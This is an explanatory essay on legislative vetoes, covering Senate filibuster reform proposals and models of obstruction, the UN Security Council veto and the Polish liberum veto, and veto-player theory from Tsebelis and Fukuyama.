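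Waiting makes sense only if the filibuster will still protect Democrats should they lose in 2028. If Republicans would abolish it anyway, Democrats gain nothing by preserving it. Trump made the same argument to Republicans in 2025, about what Democrats would do, and conservatives were still worried about this in 2026. In July the commentator Byron York warned that Democrats might eliminate the filibuster after the 2028 elections and set off a "bad series of events" (Miller (2026), in *Byron York warns of fallout if Democrats eliminate the filibuster in 2028*).

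After the midterms, Just The News' *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster* suggested that the Democrats' refusal to state their plans might give Republicans a reason to end the filibuster before January. Republicans still held both chambers until the new Congress met, so without the filibuster they could have passed the SAVE America Act and Trump could have signed it. Democrats could not have repealed it before 2029 without enough Republican votes to override his veto. The veto would also have limited what Democrats could enact by simple majority in the Senate until then.

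Fear that the other party will abolish the filibuster first has not yet persuaded either majority to do so. Each party has heard for years that the other is about to abolish it, and has seen the other try and fail. A senator who thinks the other party will probably fall a few votes short again has a reason to keep a rule that may be useful in the minority.

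## Proposals to make blocking costly again

Some senators who oppose abolishing the filibuster voted in 2022 to make it harder to use on one bill. Reformers have proposed similar general rules. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, wants to make senators who block a bill keep talking, and Norman Ornstein, a scholar of Congress, wants to make at least 41 of them keep turning up to vote. Tom Harkin, a former Iowa senator, proposed letting a minority delay a bill for weeks but not stop it.

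### Merkley's talking filibuster

Under Merkley's proposal, senators who want to block a bill would have to keep speaking on the floor until they win, give up or are too exhausted to continue. Barabak (2025), in *Oregon senator has plan to make Senate work better*, quotes him as saying that the minority should have "a voice" but "not a veto". That slightly overstates the change, because a group with enough stamina could still block a bill by talking. Merkley expects senators to save the filibuster for bills they care about. He also wants voters to see who is blocking each bill, so that they can judge those senators as heroes or "a bum" at the next election.

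Merkley's main technical change concerns the quorum. At present, tired blockers can rest by suggesting that a quorum is missing, so the majority has to keep about 50 senators close by. *Anticipating the Consequences of Filibuster Reforms* (Fong, 2023) explains that under Merkley's rule the blockers would have to keep talking even without a quorum, so most of the majority could go home to sleep.

The sponsors of one reform package built around the talking filibuster proposed it in 2011 and 2013, when their party held the majority, and the Congressional Record shows that they reintroduced it when they were in the minority. Other senators often change their minds about the filibuster when their party wins or loses the majority.

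In October 2026 Merkley announced a different plan with Steve Daines, a Montana Republican about to retire. It would end cloture votes on nominations, amendments and motions to take up a bill, but keep the one before final passage, according to *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (2026), from Merkley's office. Bills that a committee approved with support from both parties could use faster routes, some requiring only a simple majority on the floor. The plan would also remove the day's wait before a cloture vote and shorten debate, according to Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026).

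Under the outline from Merkley's office, 41 senators could still block final passage of an ordinary partisan bill without speaking, so the plan mostly reduces delay and leaves the veto in place. It would help bills that already have support in both parties. Legislative Procedure objects that the plan would also limit debate and make it harder for individual senators to offer amendments.

Roll Call thought the plan had little chance of passing soon. After the midterms, Tim Kaine of Virginia and Chris Van Hollen, then running for Democratic leader, backed it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules* (2026). Inquisitr's *Van Hollen pushes filibuster reform with 6 public backers to Schumer's 16* (2026) reported that Van Hollen also favored a talking filibuster but called reform "not a day one issue". Merkley was annoying some of the colleagues he needed to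 persuade. Political Wire's *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules* (2026) cites a report that he had blocked a vote on changes to a bipartisan permitting bill.

### Ornstein's 41 votes and Harkin's falling threshold

Under a proposal Ornstein published in 2020, a cloture vote would end debate on a bill unless at least 41 senators voted to continue it. Supporters now need 60 votes to end debate. If 55 senators voted for cloture, 35 voted against and ten were away, cloture would fail under the current rule because 55 is less than 60, but succeed under Ornstein's because 35 is less than 41.

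The blockers would have to keep 41 senators near the Capitol for as long as the filibuster lasted. The majority would still need about 51 nearby, in case the blockers stayed away and left the Senate without a quorum. But the burden would be much more even than in an all-night session under present rules, when the blockers need only one senator in the chamber.

Harkin first offered his plan in 1995 with Joe Lieberman of Connecticut. The first cloture vote on a question would need 60 votes, the next 57, then 54 and finally 51, with two days between votes. Fong calculated how many days of session a bill would take if its opponents used every available delay and the Senate met for eight hours a day:

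| Senators against the bill | Present rules | Cloture by simple majority | Harkin's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| 41 to 43 | Blocked | 11 days | 15 days |
| 44 to 46 | Blocked | 11 days | 19 days |
| 47 to 50 | Blocked | 11 days | 23 days |

The last column rises in steps of four days because each failed vote takes two days and opponents can force the whole series of votes twice, once on taking up the bill and once on the bill itself. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, a bill with all 56 Democrats in favor and all 44 Republicans against would take 19 days.

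Legislative Procedure's *How to Move the Senate from Debate to Decision* proposes bringing back a form of the previous question motion that the Senate dropped in 1806. After a set period of debate, senators could decide whether to hold a final vote. Like Harkin's plan, this would guarantee the minority time to speak and delay, but not a permanent veto.

### Why it is hard to force a talking filibuster now

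A majority can already try to make its opponents talk. In March 2026, when conservatives wanted John Thune to do this for the SAVE America Act, Legislative Procedure's *Senate Rules Can Limit Talking Filibuster* described a method. The majority would recess each night instead of adjourning, to limit each opponent to two speeches on the bill. Speakers would have to stay on the subject for the first three hours of each day's debate. A senator who insulted a colleague or a state could lose the right to speak, and the majority could table any appeal. Once the opponents ran out of speeches, the Senate would vote.

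Even with a limit of two speeches per senator, the 47 members of the Democratic caucus could have given 94 speeches on a single question. At four hours each, these would have lasted 376 hours, or nearly 16 days without a break.

Amendments could make the debate much longer, because each one renews every senator's right to two speeches. A majority can table an amendment, but the Congressional Research Service notes that nobody may interrupt a speaker to make that motion. Opponents can also demand roll calls and choose amendments that are awkward to vote against. An amendment may pass if a few members of the majority like it.

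The majority has some defenses against a talking filibuster. Legislative Procedure's *House Makes Ending Talking Filibuster Easier* says that the Senate faced fewer debatable questions after taking up the SAVE America Act because the bill arrived as a House message. *A Talking Filibuster Doesn't Guarantee Unlimited Amendments* (2026), from the Washington think tank FAI, argues that forcing opponents to talk does not mean letting them offer unlimited amendments. Republicans restricted amendments that month.

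Attendance is a harder problem. A blocking senator who suggests that a quorum is missing gives up the floor, and no one can suggest it again until other business has taken place. But a single suggestion at three in the morning can still halt the debate.

Legislative Procedure calls a final vote under this method "inevitable". That may be true if the majority is willing to stay in Washington for weeks and defeat every amendment. FAI reported that Thune, who lacked the votes to try the tactic, considered it "more complicated and risky" than people assumed.

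### The filibuster as a war of attrition

Merkley and Ornstein both expect fewer filibusters if blocking takes more effort. Fong argues that filibusters could instead become more frequent and longer, even as more bills pass. He relies on a 2016 model by Douglas Dion and three co-authors in which a talking filibuster is a war of attrition. Each side hopes to outlast the other without knowing how long the other can hold out.

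In the model, either side can be strong or weak. A strong side gains from the fight, perhaps because its voters reward it, so it never has a reason to stop. A weak side loses something every day the fight continues, which for the majority is usually floor time it could have used for other bills. Each side knows its own type but can only guess at the other's.

The majority first decides whether to bring up the bill. If it does not, the bill fails. If it does, the minority either lets the bill pass or starts a filibuster, which continues until one side quits or the session ends. If the session ends first, the bill fails.

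Fong compares the two sides to swimmers in a cold pool. Each wears a wetsuit, but neither can tell whether the other's is good. A swimmer with a cheap wetsuit may jump in anyway, hoping the other will assume it is a good one and stay out. If both are bluffing, they may both stay in and freeze for some time. The longer one stays in, the more likely the other is to think that swimmer's wetsuit is good, until one of them climbs out.

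Under present rules, blocking a bill takes the minority almost no effort, so the minority is usually strong and the majority usually weak. The majority leaves the bill alone because it expects to lose. Requiring senators to talk or attend would turn some strong minorities into weak ones. The majority would then have a better chance of winning and would take more risks.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a majority gains 10 points from passing a bill and loses 4 if it brings up a bill and fails. Suppose also that a weak minority gives in at once.

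| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the minority is strong | 90% | 50% |
| Majority's average result from bringing up a bill | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = +3 |
| What the majority does with 100 such bills | Leaves them all alone | Brings them all up |
| Talking filibusters | 0 | 50 |
| Bills passed | 0 | 50 |

In the full model, weak minorities sometimes bluff as well. They know the majority may be bluffing, so they have a reason to start a filibuster and see whether the majority gives up. This adds to the 50 filibusters in the table and makes filibusters last longer.

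Merkley could still be right if obstruction is measured by the number of bills blocked. In the example, the minority blocks 100 bills before the reform and 50 after it, but the number of floor fights increases. Senators who want to pass more bills should like this result, while those who mainly want to stop wasting time may not.

The model also predicts that fights will be most common, and longest, when both sides are probably strong or both are probably weak. Both are likely to be strong on a famous issue that divides the parties, and weak on an obscure one that few voters care about. If one side's position is much more popular, the other side will usually give way early.

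Fong's assumption that the reforms would not strengthen the majority is doubtful, because Merkley's quorum rule would spare majority senators many nights at the Capitol. Publicity could also work against the reformers. If a party's voters admire senators who hold the floor, those senators benefit from speaking, and the minority may remain strong.

The model also treats each party as a single player, which does not match what happened in March 2026. The SAVE America Act was famous and divisive, and many Republican voters wanted a fight over it. The model predicts a long talking filibuster on such a bill, but Thune never forced one because too few Republican senators were willing to take part.

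Fong does not claim to have shown that the predictions are correct. The nearest thing to a historical test is the opposite change, when blocking came to require little effort in the 1960s and 1970s. Majorities largely stopped trying to outlast their opponents, and silent filibusters replaced long speeches, as the model predicts. But the Senate was also getting busier, which left the majority less time to wait and could have had the same effect. A better test would be to adopt one of the reforms and then count how many bills with 51 to 59 supporters reached the floor, how many passed and how long they took.

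### Four bills and 46 days

Harkin's plan would lead to a different kind of contest because everyone would know the majority could win by waiting. Harkin expected both sides to compromise, the minority because it would eventually lose and the majority to save time. Defenders of the filibuster expect the majority to wait out the delay and ignore the minority. Sarah Binder has suggested that majorities would often drop a bill rather than spend so much time on it.

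Fong and Krehbiel (2018), in *Limited Obstruction*, offer a model in which all three can happen. The minority first announces how long it will delay each bill. The majority then chooses which bills to pass in the time it has. Fong's later paper applies the model to Harkin's plan, with a majority of 51, a minority of 49 and 46 days of session. The majority wants four bills, all of which would hurt the minority:

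| Bill | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −13 |
| B | 7 | −9 |
| C | 4 | −3 |
| D | 4 | −4 |

With 49 senators, the minority can make any bill take 23 days. If it does this to all four bills, the majority has time for two and picks A and B. The majority gets 17 and the minority gets −22.

The minority can do better by cooperating on some bills. It threatens the full 23 days on A and B but offers to let C and D through in 11 days each. The majority can now pass A, C and D in 45 days. That gives it 18, which is better than 17, so it accepts and drops B. The minority's result is −13 − 3 − 4 = −20. (One table in Fong's paper misprints this as −21.)

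| Rules and strategy | Bills passed | Days used | Majority's result | Minority's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules, minority blocks everything | None | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Harkin's plan, full delay on every bill | A and B | 46 | 17 | −22 |
| Harkin's plan, less delay on C and D | A, C and D | 45 | 18 | −20 |
| Cloture by simple majority, 11 days per bill | All four | 44 | 25 | −29 |

The deal works because the two sides rank the bills differently. C and D together are worth 8 to the majority, slightly more than B. They hurt the minority by only 7, while B would hurt it by 9. If the minority disliked every bill exactly as much as the majority liked it, no trade could help both sides, and the minority would do best to delay everything.

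The minority cannot offer the majority enough to stop bill A. Even if the minority let B, C and D through quickly, the majority would gain only 15, and it can always get 17 by passing A and B. So the majority forces A through, as the filibuster's defenders fear. The majority gives up on B, as Binder expects, and compromises on C and D, as Harkin hopes. In general, a power to delay does little against the majority's top priority and more against bills that the majority wants only moderately and the minority hates.

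These results depend on the majority being able to pass any bill it has time for and the minority keeping its promises. In the basic model, the minority also acts as one player. If several obstructers act independently, a deal has to satisfy all of them, so deals are rarer. This matters in the Senate, where one senator can refuse unanimous consent and slow a bill that party leaders have agreed to let through.

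Fong and Krehbiel illustrate the model with the last weeks of 2010. Republicans were about to take over the House, so they had strong reason to delay until the session ended. Yet they put up little resistance to a nuclear arms treaty with Russia and to the repeal of a ban on openly gay troops, although most of them opposed both. Fong and Krehbiel suggest that delay would have let Democrats spend the time on a campaign finance bill that Republicans opposed even more strongly.

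Fong and Krehbiel say that this is not a test, and they chose the payoffs in their example. The campaign finance bill also fits poorly because it had already failed a cloture vote by one vote, so Democrats may not have been able to pass it however long they waited.

Nominations since 2013 come closer to the model's conditions, because the minority can delay nominees but a united majority can confirm them all. Under the model, the minority should let acceptable nominees through quickly and save its delays for the ones it dislikes most. The two parties were reportedly close to a deal of this kind in the summer of 2025, but the talks collapsed, and Democrats kept refusing consent for every civilian nominee. Refusing consent for all of them is the right strategy in the model if no trade can help both sides. Testing the model here would require knowing how strongly each side felt about the nominees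 before the bargaining began, since otherwise either outcome fits the model.

The model also treats the maximum delay as fixed. In September 2025 Republicans changed the rules to confirm nominees in large groups, which removed most of the minority's power to delay them. Under Harkin's plan, a majority tired of spending 23 days on each bill could use the same maneuver to shorten the wait.

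## Vetoes a majority cannot abolish: the UN Security Council and the Polish liberum veto

A Senate majority can abolish the filibuster because it has final authority over the Senate's rules. An entrenched veto is one that nobody can remove without its holders' consent, however much it harms everyone else. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have held such a veto since 1945. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single member of parliament could undo a whole session's work, and the nobles who ran the country abolished that right only in 1791, four years before their state disappeared.

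### Article 27 and the bargain of 1945

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorize force, and its decisions can bind every UN member. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms, while China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any decision. Decisions that are not procedural also need the agreement of the permanent members, so any one of the five can defeat a resolution that the other 14 members support.

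Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States settled on this formula at Yalta in February 1945. Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council, gives their reasons in *Living with the Veto* (2026). The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had let any member of its council block action, which led to gridlock. It had also faltered without the United States. Limiting the veto to the great powers would reduce gridlock and give those powers a reason to join. Governments also accepted that a great power should be able to block military action that might involve its own troops.

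Smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference that spring, particularly to a veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would have to add, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. The smaller states gave in because everyone there knew that the great powers could refuse to join.

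### Why each permanent member can block reform

Article 108 of the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of all member states to ratify it, "including all the permanent members". With 193 member states, an amendment needs 129 ratifications, but any one of the five permanent members can block it by refusing to ratify, even if the other 192 states do.

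Article 109 allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. But the conference's proposals need the same ratifications as any other amendment.

Permanent members sometimes accept amendments they dislike. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the General Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15 and to raise the number of votes needed for a decision accordingly. Of the five permanent members, only China voted for the change, which left the veto intact, but all five had ratified it by August 1965.

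The Council has used something like the nuclear option. In 1959 the Soviet Union voted against sending a subcommittee to Laos and insisted that the question was not procedural. The Council's president ruled that it was procedural, so the Soviet vote did not count as a veto. Council members have not used this method against vetoes on sanctions or force. A Council majority that overruled Russia or the United States would still need governments willing to enforce the decision against a great power, whereas a Senate majority that overrules the minority can confirm its judges the same day.

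### Who has used the veto

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives these totals up to April 7, 2026:

| Permanent member | Vetoes on applications to join the UN | Vetoes on peace and security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 |
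| Total | 60 | 260 | 320 |

Russia has since cast at least two more vetoes and China at least one. The 320 vetoes blocked fewer than 320 proposals, because two or three permanent members often vetoed the same one. Sievers and Daws (2025) point out in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that the Soviet total is also inflated. Some countries applied for membership repeatedly, and the Soviet Union vetoed each application in response to what it saw as a Western effort to keep out socialist states.

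In the UN's first two decades, the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. Decolonization then brought in many new members less likely to side with Washington. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since used the power more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. France and the United Kingdom have not vetoed anything since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution condemning the US invasion of Panama.

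Vetoes blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. From 1990 to 2014 they blocked 30, or 1.2 a year, and from 2015 to 2024 they blocked 37, or 3.7 a year. Fourteen of those 37 concerned Syria's civil war. Like cloture counts, these figures leave out proposals stopped by a threat alone. Diplomats call this the pocket veto, and it leaves few written records because sponsors rarely circulate a draft they expect to fail.

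Sponsors also weaken drafts in advance. In April 2026 Bahrain proposed a resolution on protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, report that its backers repeatedly softened it, hoping Russia and China would abstain. Both still vetoed it, against 11 votes in favor. In September the same two countries blocked a panel of experts from continuing to monitor sanctions on Iran, again against 11 votes in favor, according to Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*. The sanctions stayed in force.

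A veto can also end something that already exists, if it needs regular renewal. On October 30, 2026, the Council considered the future of its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims. An American draft would have backed Morocco's claim and closed the mission in April 2027. It won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it (The Rio Times, *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*, 2026). Russia's own draft, to extend the mission for a year, then got three votes. The mandate therefore ran out the next day (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). Russia wanted the mission to continue, but its veto closed it six months earlier than the American plan would have.

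### Adjustments that leave the veto in place

The Security Council first adjusted the veto through practice. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which could easily mean that all five must vote yes. From the 1940s the Council instead treated an abstention as consent, and the International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971. The practice also helps the permanent members, since one that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without endorsing it.

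The Council has also largely stopped observing a limit on the veto. Article 27 says that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, according to Security Council Report, but one scholar found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990, and compliance since 1960 has been extremely rare. Several governments argue that Russia broke the rule by voting on drafts about its own war in Ukraine. The other permanent members have had little reason to press the point, because they might have to abstain themselves. Unlike in the Senate, where majorities have reinterpreted rules to weaken the minority, the Council's veto holders have interpreted a rule in their own favor.

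In 1950, with the Council deadlocked over Korea, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly recommend collective measures, even armed force, when a veto keeps the Council from acting. Any nine Council members can vote to refer a question to the Assembly, because the referral is procedural and cannot be vetoed. The Council has done this eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly can only recommend, but some of its recommendations have had results. In 2022 it called for a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up.

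In 2015, France and Mexico asked the permanent members to give up the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity. France is the only permanent member among the 107 states that support the idea. The same year, the ACT group, an alliance of 27 smaller and medium-sized states, wrote a code of conduct under which all Council members would promise not to vote against credible draft resolutions to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The 130 states that support the code include only two permanent members, France and the United Kingdom, both of which had already stopped using the veto.

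Resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted in April 2022, requires the Assembly to debate the matter within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing it in an emergency session. Three permanent members, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, co-sponsored the resolution two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A member that casts a veto does not have to explain it, though through 2025 every one chose to speak. In the debate on the Iran veto on October 1, 2026, a Chinese diplomat said that his country had voted no to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

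Jeff Merkley hopes that a talking filibuster would discourage obstruction partly by exposing it, and the UN has now tried exposure alone. Sievers and Daws count 17 draft resolutions vetoed between the adoption of Resolution 76/262 and September 2025, about five a year, more than before. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain the increase, and there might have been more vetoes without the debates the resolution requires. But criticism after a veto is unlikely to sway a government that has decided to protect an ally in a war.

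### Would the UN survive without the veto?

The main defense of the veto is that the Council has the legal power to order sanctions or force against anyone. Without a veto, nine or ten governments could order action against a country with nuclear weapons. That country would either resist, which could mean a world war, or leave the UN, which would then have no influence over it. In 1945 the sponsoring governments said they could not be expected to accept such serious duties under decisions they had opposed. Russia adds that the veto forces Council members to compromise. It sometimes does, as in July 2022, when the Council agreed on aid deliveries into Syria only days after a Russian veto.

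Critics reply that this defense covers very few actual vetoes. No one was likely to go to war with a nuclear power over Bangladesh's application to join the UN, which China vetoed in 1972, or over a panel of experts on Iran. Many vetoes protect an ally rather than the permanent member itself. In 2001 an international commission on humanitarian intervention proposed that permanent members not veto military action to protect civilians if it had majority support and their own vital interests were not involved.

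The UN could probably survive a narrower veto, as critics argue, but somebody would have to decide which interests are vital, and a permanent member outvoted on that question would have the same reasons to resist or leave. The case for the veto is therefore strong for decisions aimed at the five permanent members and weak for most others, but any of the five could block an amendment limiting the veto to decisions aimed at them.

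### One deputy against the Polish parliament

The liberum veto, Latin for "free veto", belonged to far more people than the Security Council veto does. The parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the Sejm, normally met every two years for six weeks. Its deputies represented local assemblies of nobles, who regarded one another as equals and thought no law should bind them without general consent. Any deputy could stop the proceedings by declaring that he did not allow them. Because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, his objection also voided everything the deputies had already agreed in that session.

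For a long time, deputies persuaded objectors to give way. In 1652 Władysław Siciński objected to extending a session beyond six weeks and left, and the presiding officer accepted that one man's protest was enough to end it. Other deputies soon began ending sessions before the six weeks were up. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Under Augustus III (1733–1763), only one session passed any laws.

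A large assembly can often fail to reach unanimity even if nearly every member is reasonable. Suppose that 200 deputies each have a 1 in 500 chance of objecting, independently. The chance that nobody objects is 0.998^200, or about 67 percent, so about a third of sessions fail. If each deputy's chance of objecting rises to 1 in 100, 87 percent of sessions fail. The actual objections were not independent. Great landowners objected through deputies who depended on them, and foreign ambassadors paid for vetoes. An ambassador needed to bribe only one deputy, while stopping a bill in the US Senate would take 41 senators.

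### Confederations and foreign protectors

The liberum veto was formally as entrenched as the veto in the Security Council, since any deputy could veto its abolition. But Polish nobles could bypass it by forming a confederation, a sworn league for a stated purpose, because a Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority vote. Reformers used one in 1764 to strengthen the treasury and the army's administration.

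Russia and Prussia wanted a weak neighbor, and in 1764 they secretly agreed to preserve the Polish constitution. When the king's supporters tried to limit the veto two years later, both powers threatened war. In 1768 a Sejm watched by Russian troops kept the veto for major matters of state, and a treaty made Russia the guarantor of the arrangement, so a Polish majority could not abolish the veto without facing the Russian army.

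The guarantors were not attached to the veto. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of the Commonwealth's territory and demanded that the Sejm approve. The Sejm met as a confederation so that no single deputy could block approval. Around the same time Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whom Polish nobles had asked for advice, proposed keeping the veto for fundamental laws only and trying anyone who used it before a court that would have to either execute him or honor him for life.

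The reformers got their chance in 1788, when Russia was fighting the Ottoman Empire and Sweden. A new Sejm met as a confederation and voted to expand the army to 100,000 men. On May 3, 1791, while many opponents were still away for Easter, it adopted a constitution that introduced majority voting and abolished both the liberum veto and confederations. Russia made peace with the Ottomans the following January and invaded Poland in May, supported by Polish nobles who wanted the old liberties back. Russia and Prussia took more Polish land in 1793, and in 1795 they and Austria divided the rest.

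### What each veto cost

The veto left the Polish nobles with an army too small to defend them. The Sejm had fixed the army's size at 24,000 men in 1717, and vetoes that broke up later sessions left kings without the taxes to enlarge it. Prussia, a much smaller country, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740. The veto was one of several causes of the partitions. Feuding landowners and elected kings with interests abroad also weakened the state, and three strong neighbors wanted its land. Abolishing the veto hastened the Commonwealth's end, because Russia saw that the country might recover.

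The harm done by the Security Council's veto is harder to establish. Vetoes and threats of vetoes hampered the Council's response to mass killing in Rwanda, Syria and elsewhere, but nobody knows how many lives a resolution would have saved. Governments can also act without the Council's authorization, as NATO did when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, whereas a Polish king needed the Sejm's consent for a national tax. In return for the veto, the UN has kept all five great powers as members for more than 80 years.

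The two vetoes also harm different people. The nobles who defended the liberum veto eventually lost their own state, and by 1791 many of them had seen that danger and voted to give up the veto. The wars that the Security Council fails to stop mostly kill people outside the five countries that hold the veto, so those five governments have much less reason to give it up.

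## Does blocking power do more harm than good?

The liberum veto helped destroy Poland, while the Security Council veto has helped keep the great powers in the UN. The filibuster's effects are less dramatic and harder to measure. Critics say it keeps Congress from solving problems that most voters want solved, and defenders reply that it keeps narrow majorities from passing bad laws. Political scientists have tested parts of both claims, and neither is fully supported.

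### Fukuyama's case against vetoes

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the American system a vetocracy, meaning that so many actors can block decisions that government cannot act. His argument in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) begins with Americans' old distrust of government, which leads Congress to give agencies little freedom and to let private parties enforce much of the law in court. In the 1970s, for example, the Port of Oakland in California planned to dredge its harbor for larger ships. Many federal and state agencies had to approve the plan, and opponents challenged one version after another in court. The final plan came in 1994 and cost many times the original estimate.

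A system with so many points of entry also suits interest groups. Washington had 175 registered lobbying firms in 1971 and 2,500 ten years later. A lobbyist in a country with disciplined parties gains little by winning over one legislator, but in Congress a single committee chair can change a bill.

Polarization then turns these weaknesses into paralysis. When the parties are far apart and about equally popular, each has reason to use every veto it holds. The government performs badly, voters trust it even less, and Congress becomes less willing to let agencies act. Fukuyama contrasts the American budget process with Britain's, where Treasury officials draft the budget and the House of Commons usually accepts or rejects it within a week or two. Congress takes months and wins votes by offering deals to individual members.

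The comparison shows that Britain passes budgets faster, but not that its budgets are better. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, adds that Britain and the United States also differ in their courts, bureaucracies and party discipline, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of vetoes. The filibuster is also only a small part of what worries Fukuyama, and abolishing it would not have sped up the deepening of Oakland's harbor, for example.

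### Why more vetoes mean fewer changes

George Tsebelis made the idea more precise by defining a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. A new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it.

The number of vetoes matters less than how far apart the veto holders' views are. Tsebelis (2000) shows in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that adding a veto player whose views lie between those of two existing ones makes no difference, because the new player will also accept any change that both of them like. A French president can be a large obstacle to change, but is no real obstacle when the parliamentary majority comes from the same camp. Polarization can therefore produce gridlock without anyone gaining a new veto.

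Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress. In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik sets out the order of moves in Krehbiel's model. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves the status quo alone. The senator whose vote decides whether cloture succeeds then accepts or blocks the bill. If it passes, the president can sign or veto it, and two-thirds of Congress can override a veto.

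Suppose that 35 senators want a minimum wage of $8 an hour, ten want $10, ten want $12, ten want $14 and 35 want $16. Each prefers whichever wage is closer to that figure. The median senators want $12, and so, to keep things simple, does the House. In the first two columns of results, the president signs whatever passes:

| Current wage | Simple majority | 60 votes needed | 60 votes needed, and the president wants $8 |
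|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | Rises to $12 | Rises to almost $12 | Stuck |
| $10 | Rises to $12 | Stuck | Stuck |
| $12 | Stays at $12 | Stays at $12 | Stays at $12 |
| $14 | Falls to $12 | Stuck | Stuck |
| $16 | Falls to $12 | Falls to just above $12 | Falls to just above $12 |

Raising the wage from $10 to $12 has 55 supporters, five too few for cloture. If the wage starts at $8, the ten senators who want $10 also favor a raise, which gives it 65 votes, enough for cloture. The 60-vote rule therefore protects policies near the center and leaves extreme ones open to large changes. A wage that starts at $8 even ends up closer to what the median senators want than one that starts at $10. If the president wants $8, however, 65 votes are not enough, because overriding a veto takes 67.

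The example also shows why gridlock does not require divided government. One party could hold the House, the Senate and the presidency and still be unable to change a wage of $10. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* draws this conclusion and also explains why the coalitions that pass laws are usually large and bipartisan.

The model leaves out parties and interest groups. It treats each issue separately, although real senators can trade a higher wage for a tax cut the other side wants. The model also assumes that a minority always uses its veto, which was untrue for most of the Senate's history.

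Europe provides a rough test of the basic prediction. Until 1987, each government in the European Community could in practice veto legislation in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act let a large majority of governments decide many questions instead. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments had agreed to the new rule partly because they wanted a single market, so the rule alone may not fully explain the result. Tsebelis also found that European governments with more veto players passed fewer major labor laws, although the number of laws passed doesn't show whether a country needed them.

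### The case for making change hard

One argument for supermajority rules is that people need stable laws. A company deciding whether to build a power plant wants to know that the next Congress won't rewrite the law. Kyrsten Sinema and John Curtis used a version of this argument to defend the filibuster.

But policy can change even when a rule blocks legislation. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to make more decisions when the legislature cannot act. A president can issue a regulation that the next president withdraws, and companies may find such regulations less predictable than a law passed by 51 senators.

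Defenders also say that obstruction gives the Senate time to find mistakes. *The Majoritarian Filibuster* (Eidelson, 2013) quotes Bill Frenzel, a former Republican congressman, who wrote in 1995 that it keeps "whimsical, immature, and ultimately unpopular bills" from becoming law. But a power to delay bills would provide time to find mistakes without letting a minority block them. Tom Harkin's proposal would give a minority several weeks to persuade the rest of the Senate or the public that a bill is flawed.

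A stronger argument for a veto is that it can protect a minority with much more at stake than the majority. Suppose a bill gives 55 people $10 each and costs 45 others $100 each. It does far more harm than good, but it passes if everyone votes in their own interest. A veto would let the 45 stop it, but it would also let them stop a bill that cost them $10 each and gave the other 55 people $100 each.

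A veto can separate these cases only if its users must give something up to use it, and the silent filibuster requires senators to give up very little. The filibuster also doesn't protect a minority of 30 senators, however strongly they feel. For decades, it helped southern senators deny equal rights to a much less powerful minority.

Vetoes can also restrain a leader whom a narrow majority is unwilling to oppose. Even The American Interest, the magazine that Fukuyama chaired, credited checks and balances with turning back some of President Trump's worst instincts. This supports having some vetoes in a political system, but it does not show that the Senate needs the filibuster in addition to the courts, the House and the president.

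### How much of a majority's program the filibuster stops

Curry and Lee (2022) measured the damage in *One Obstacle among Many* by tracking 284 priorities of congressional majority parties from 1985 to 2020. They took the priorities from party leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for leaders, then used press coverage to judge whether the party got most, some or none of what it wanted.

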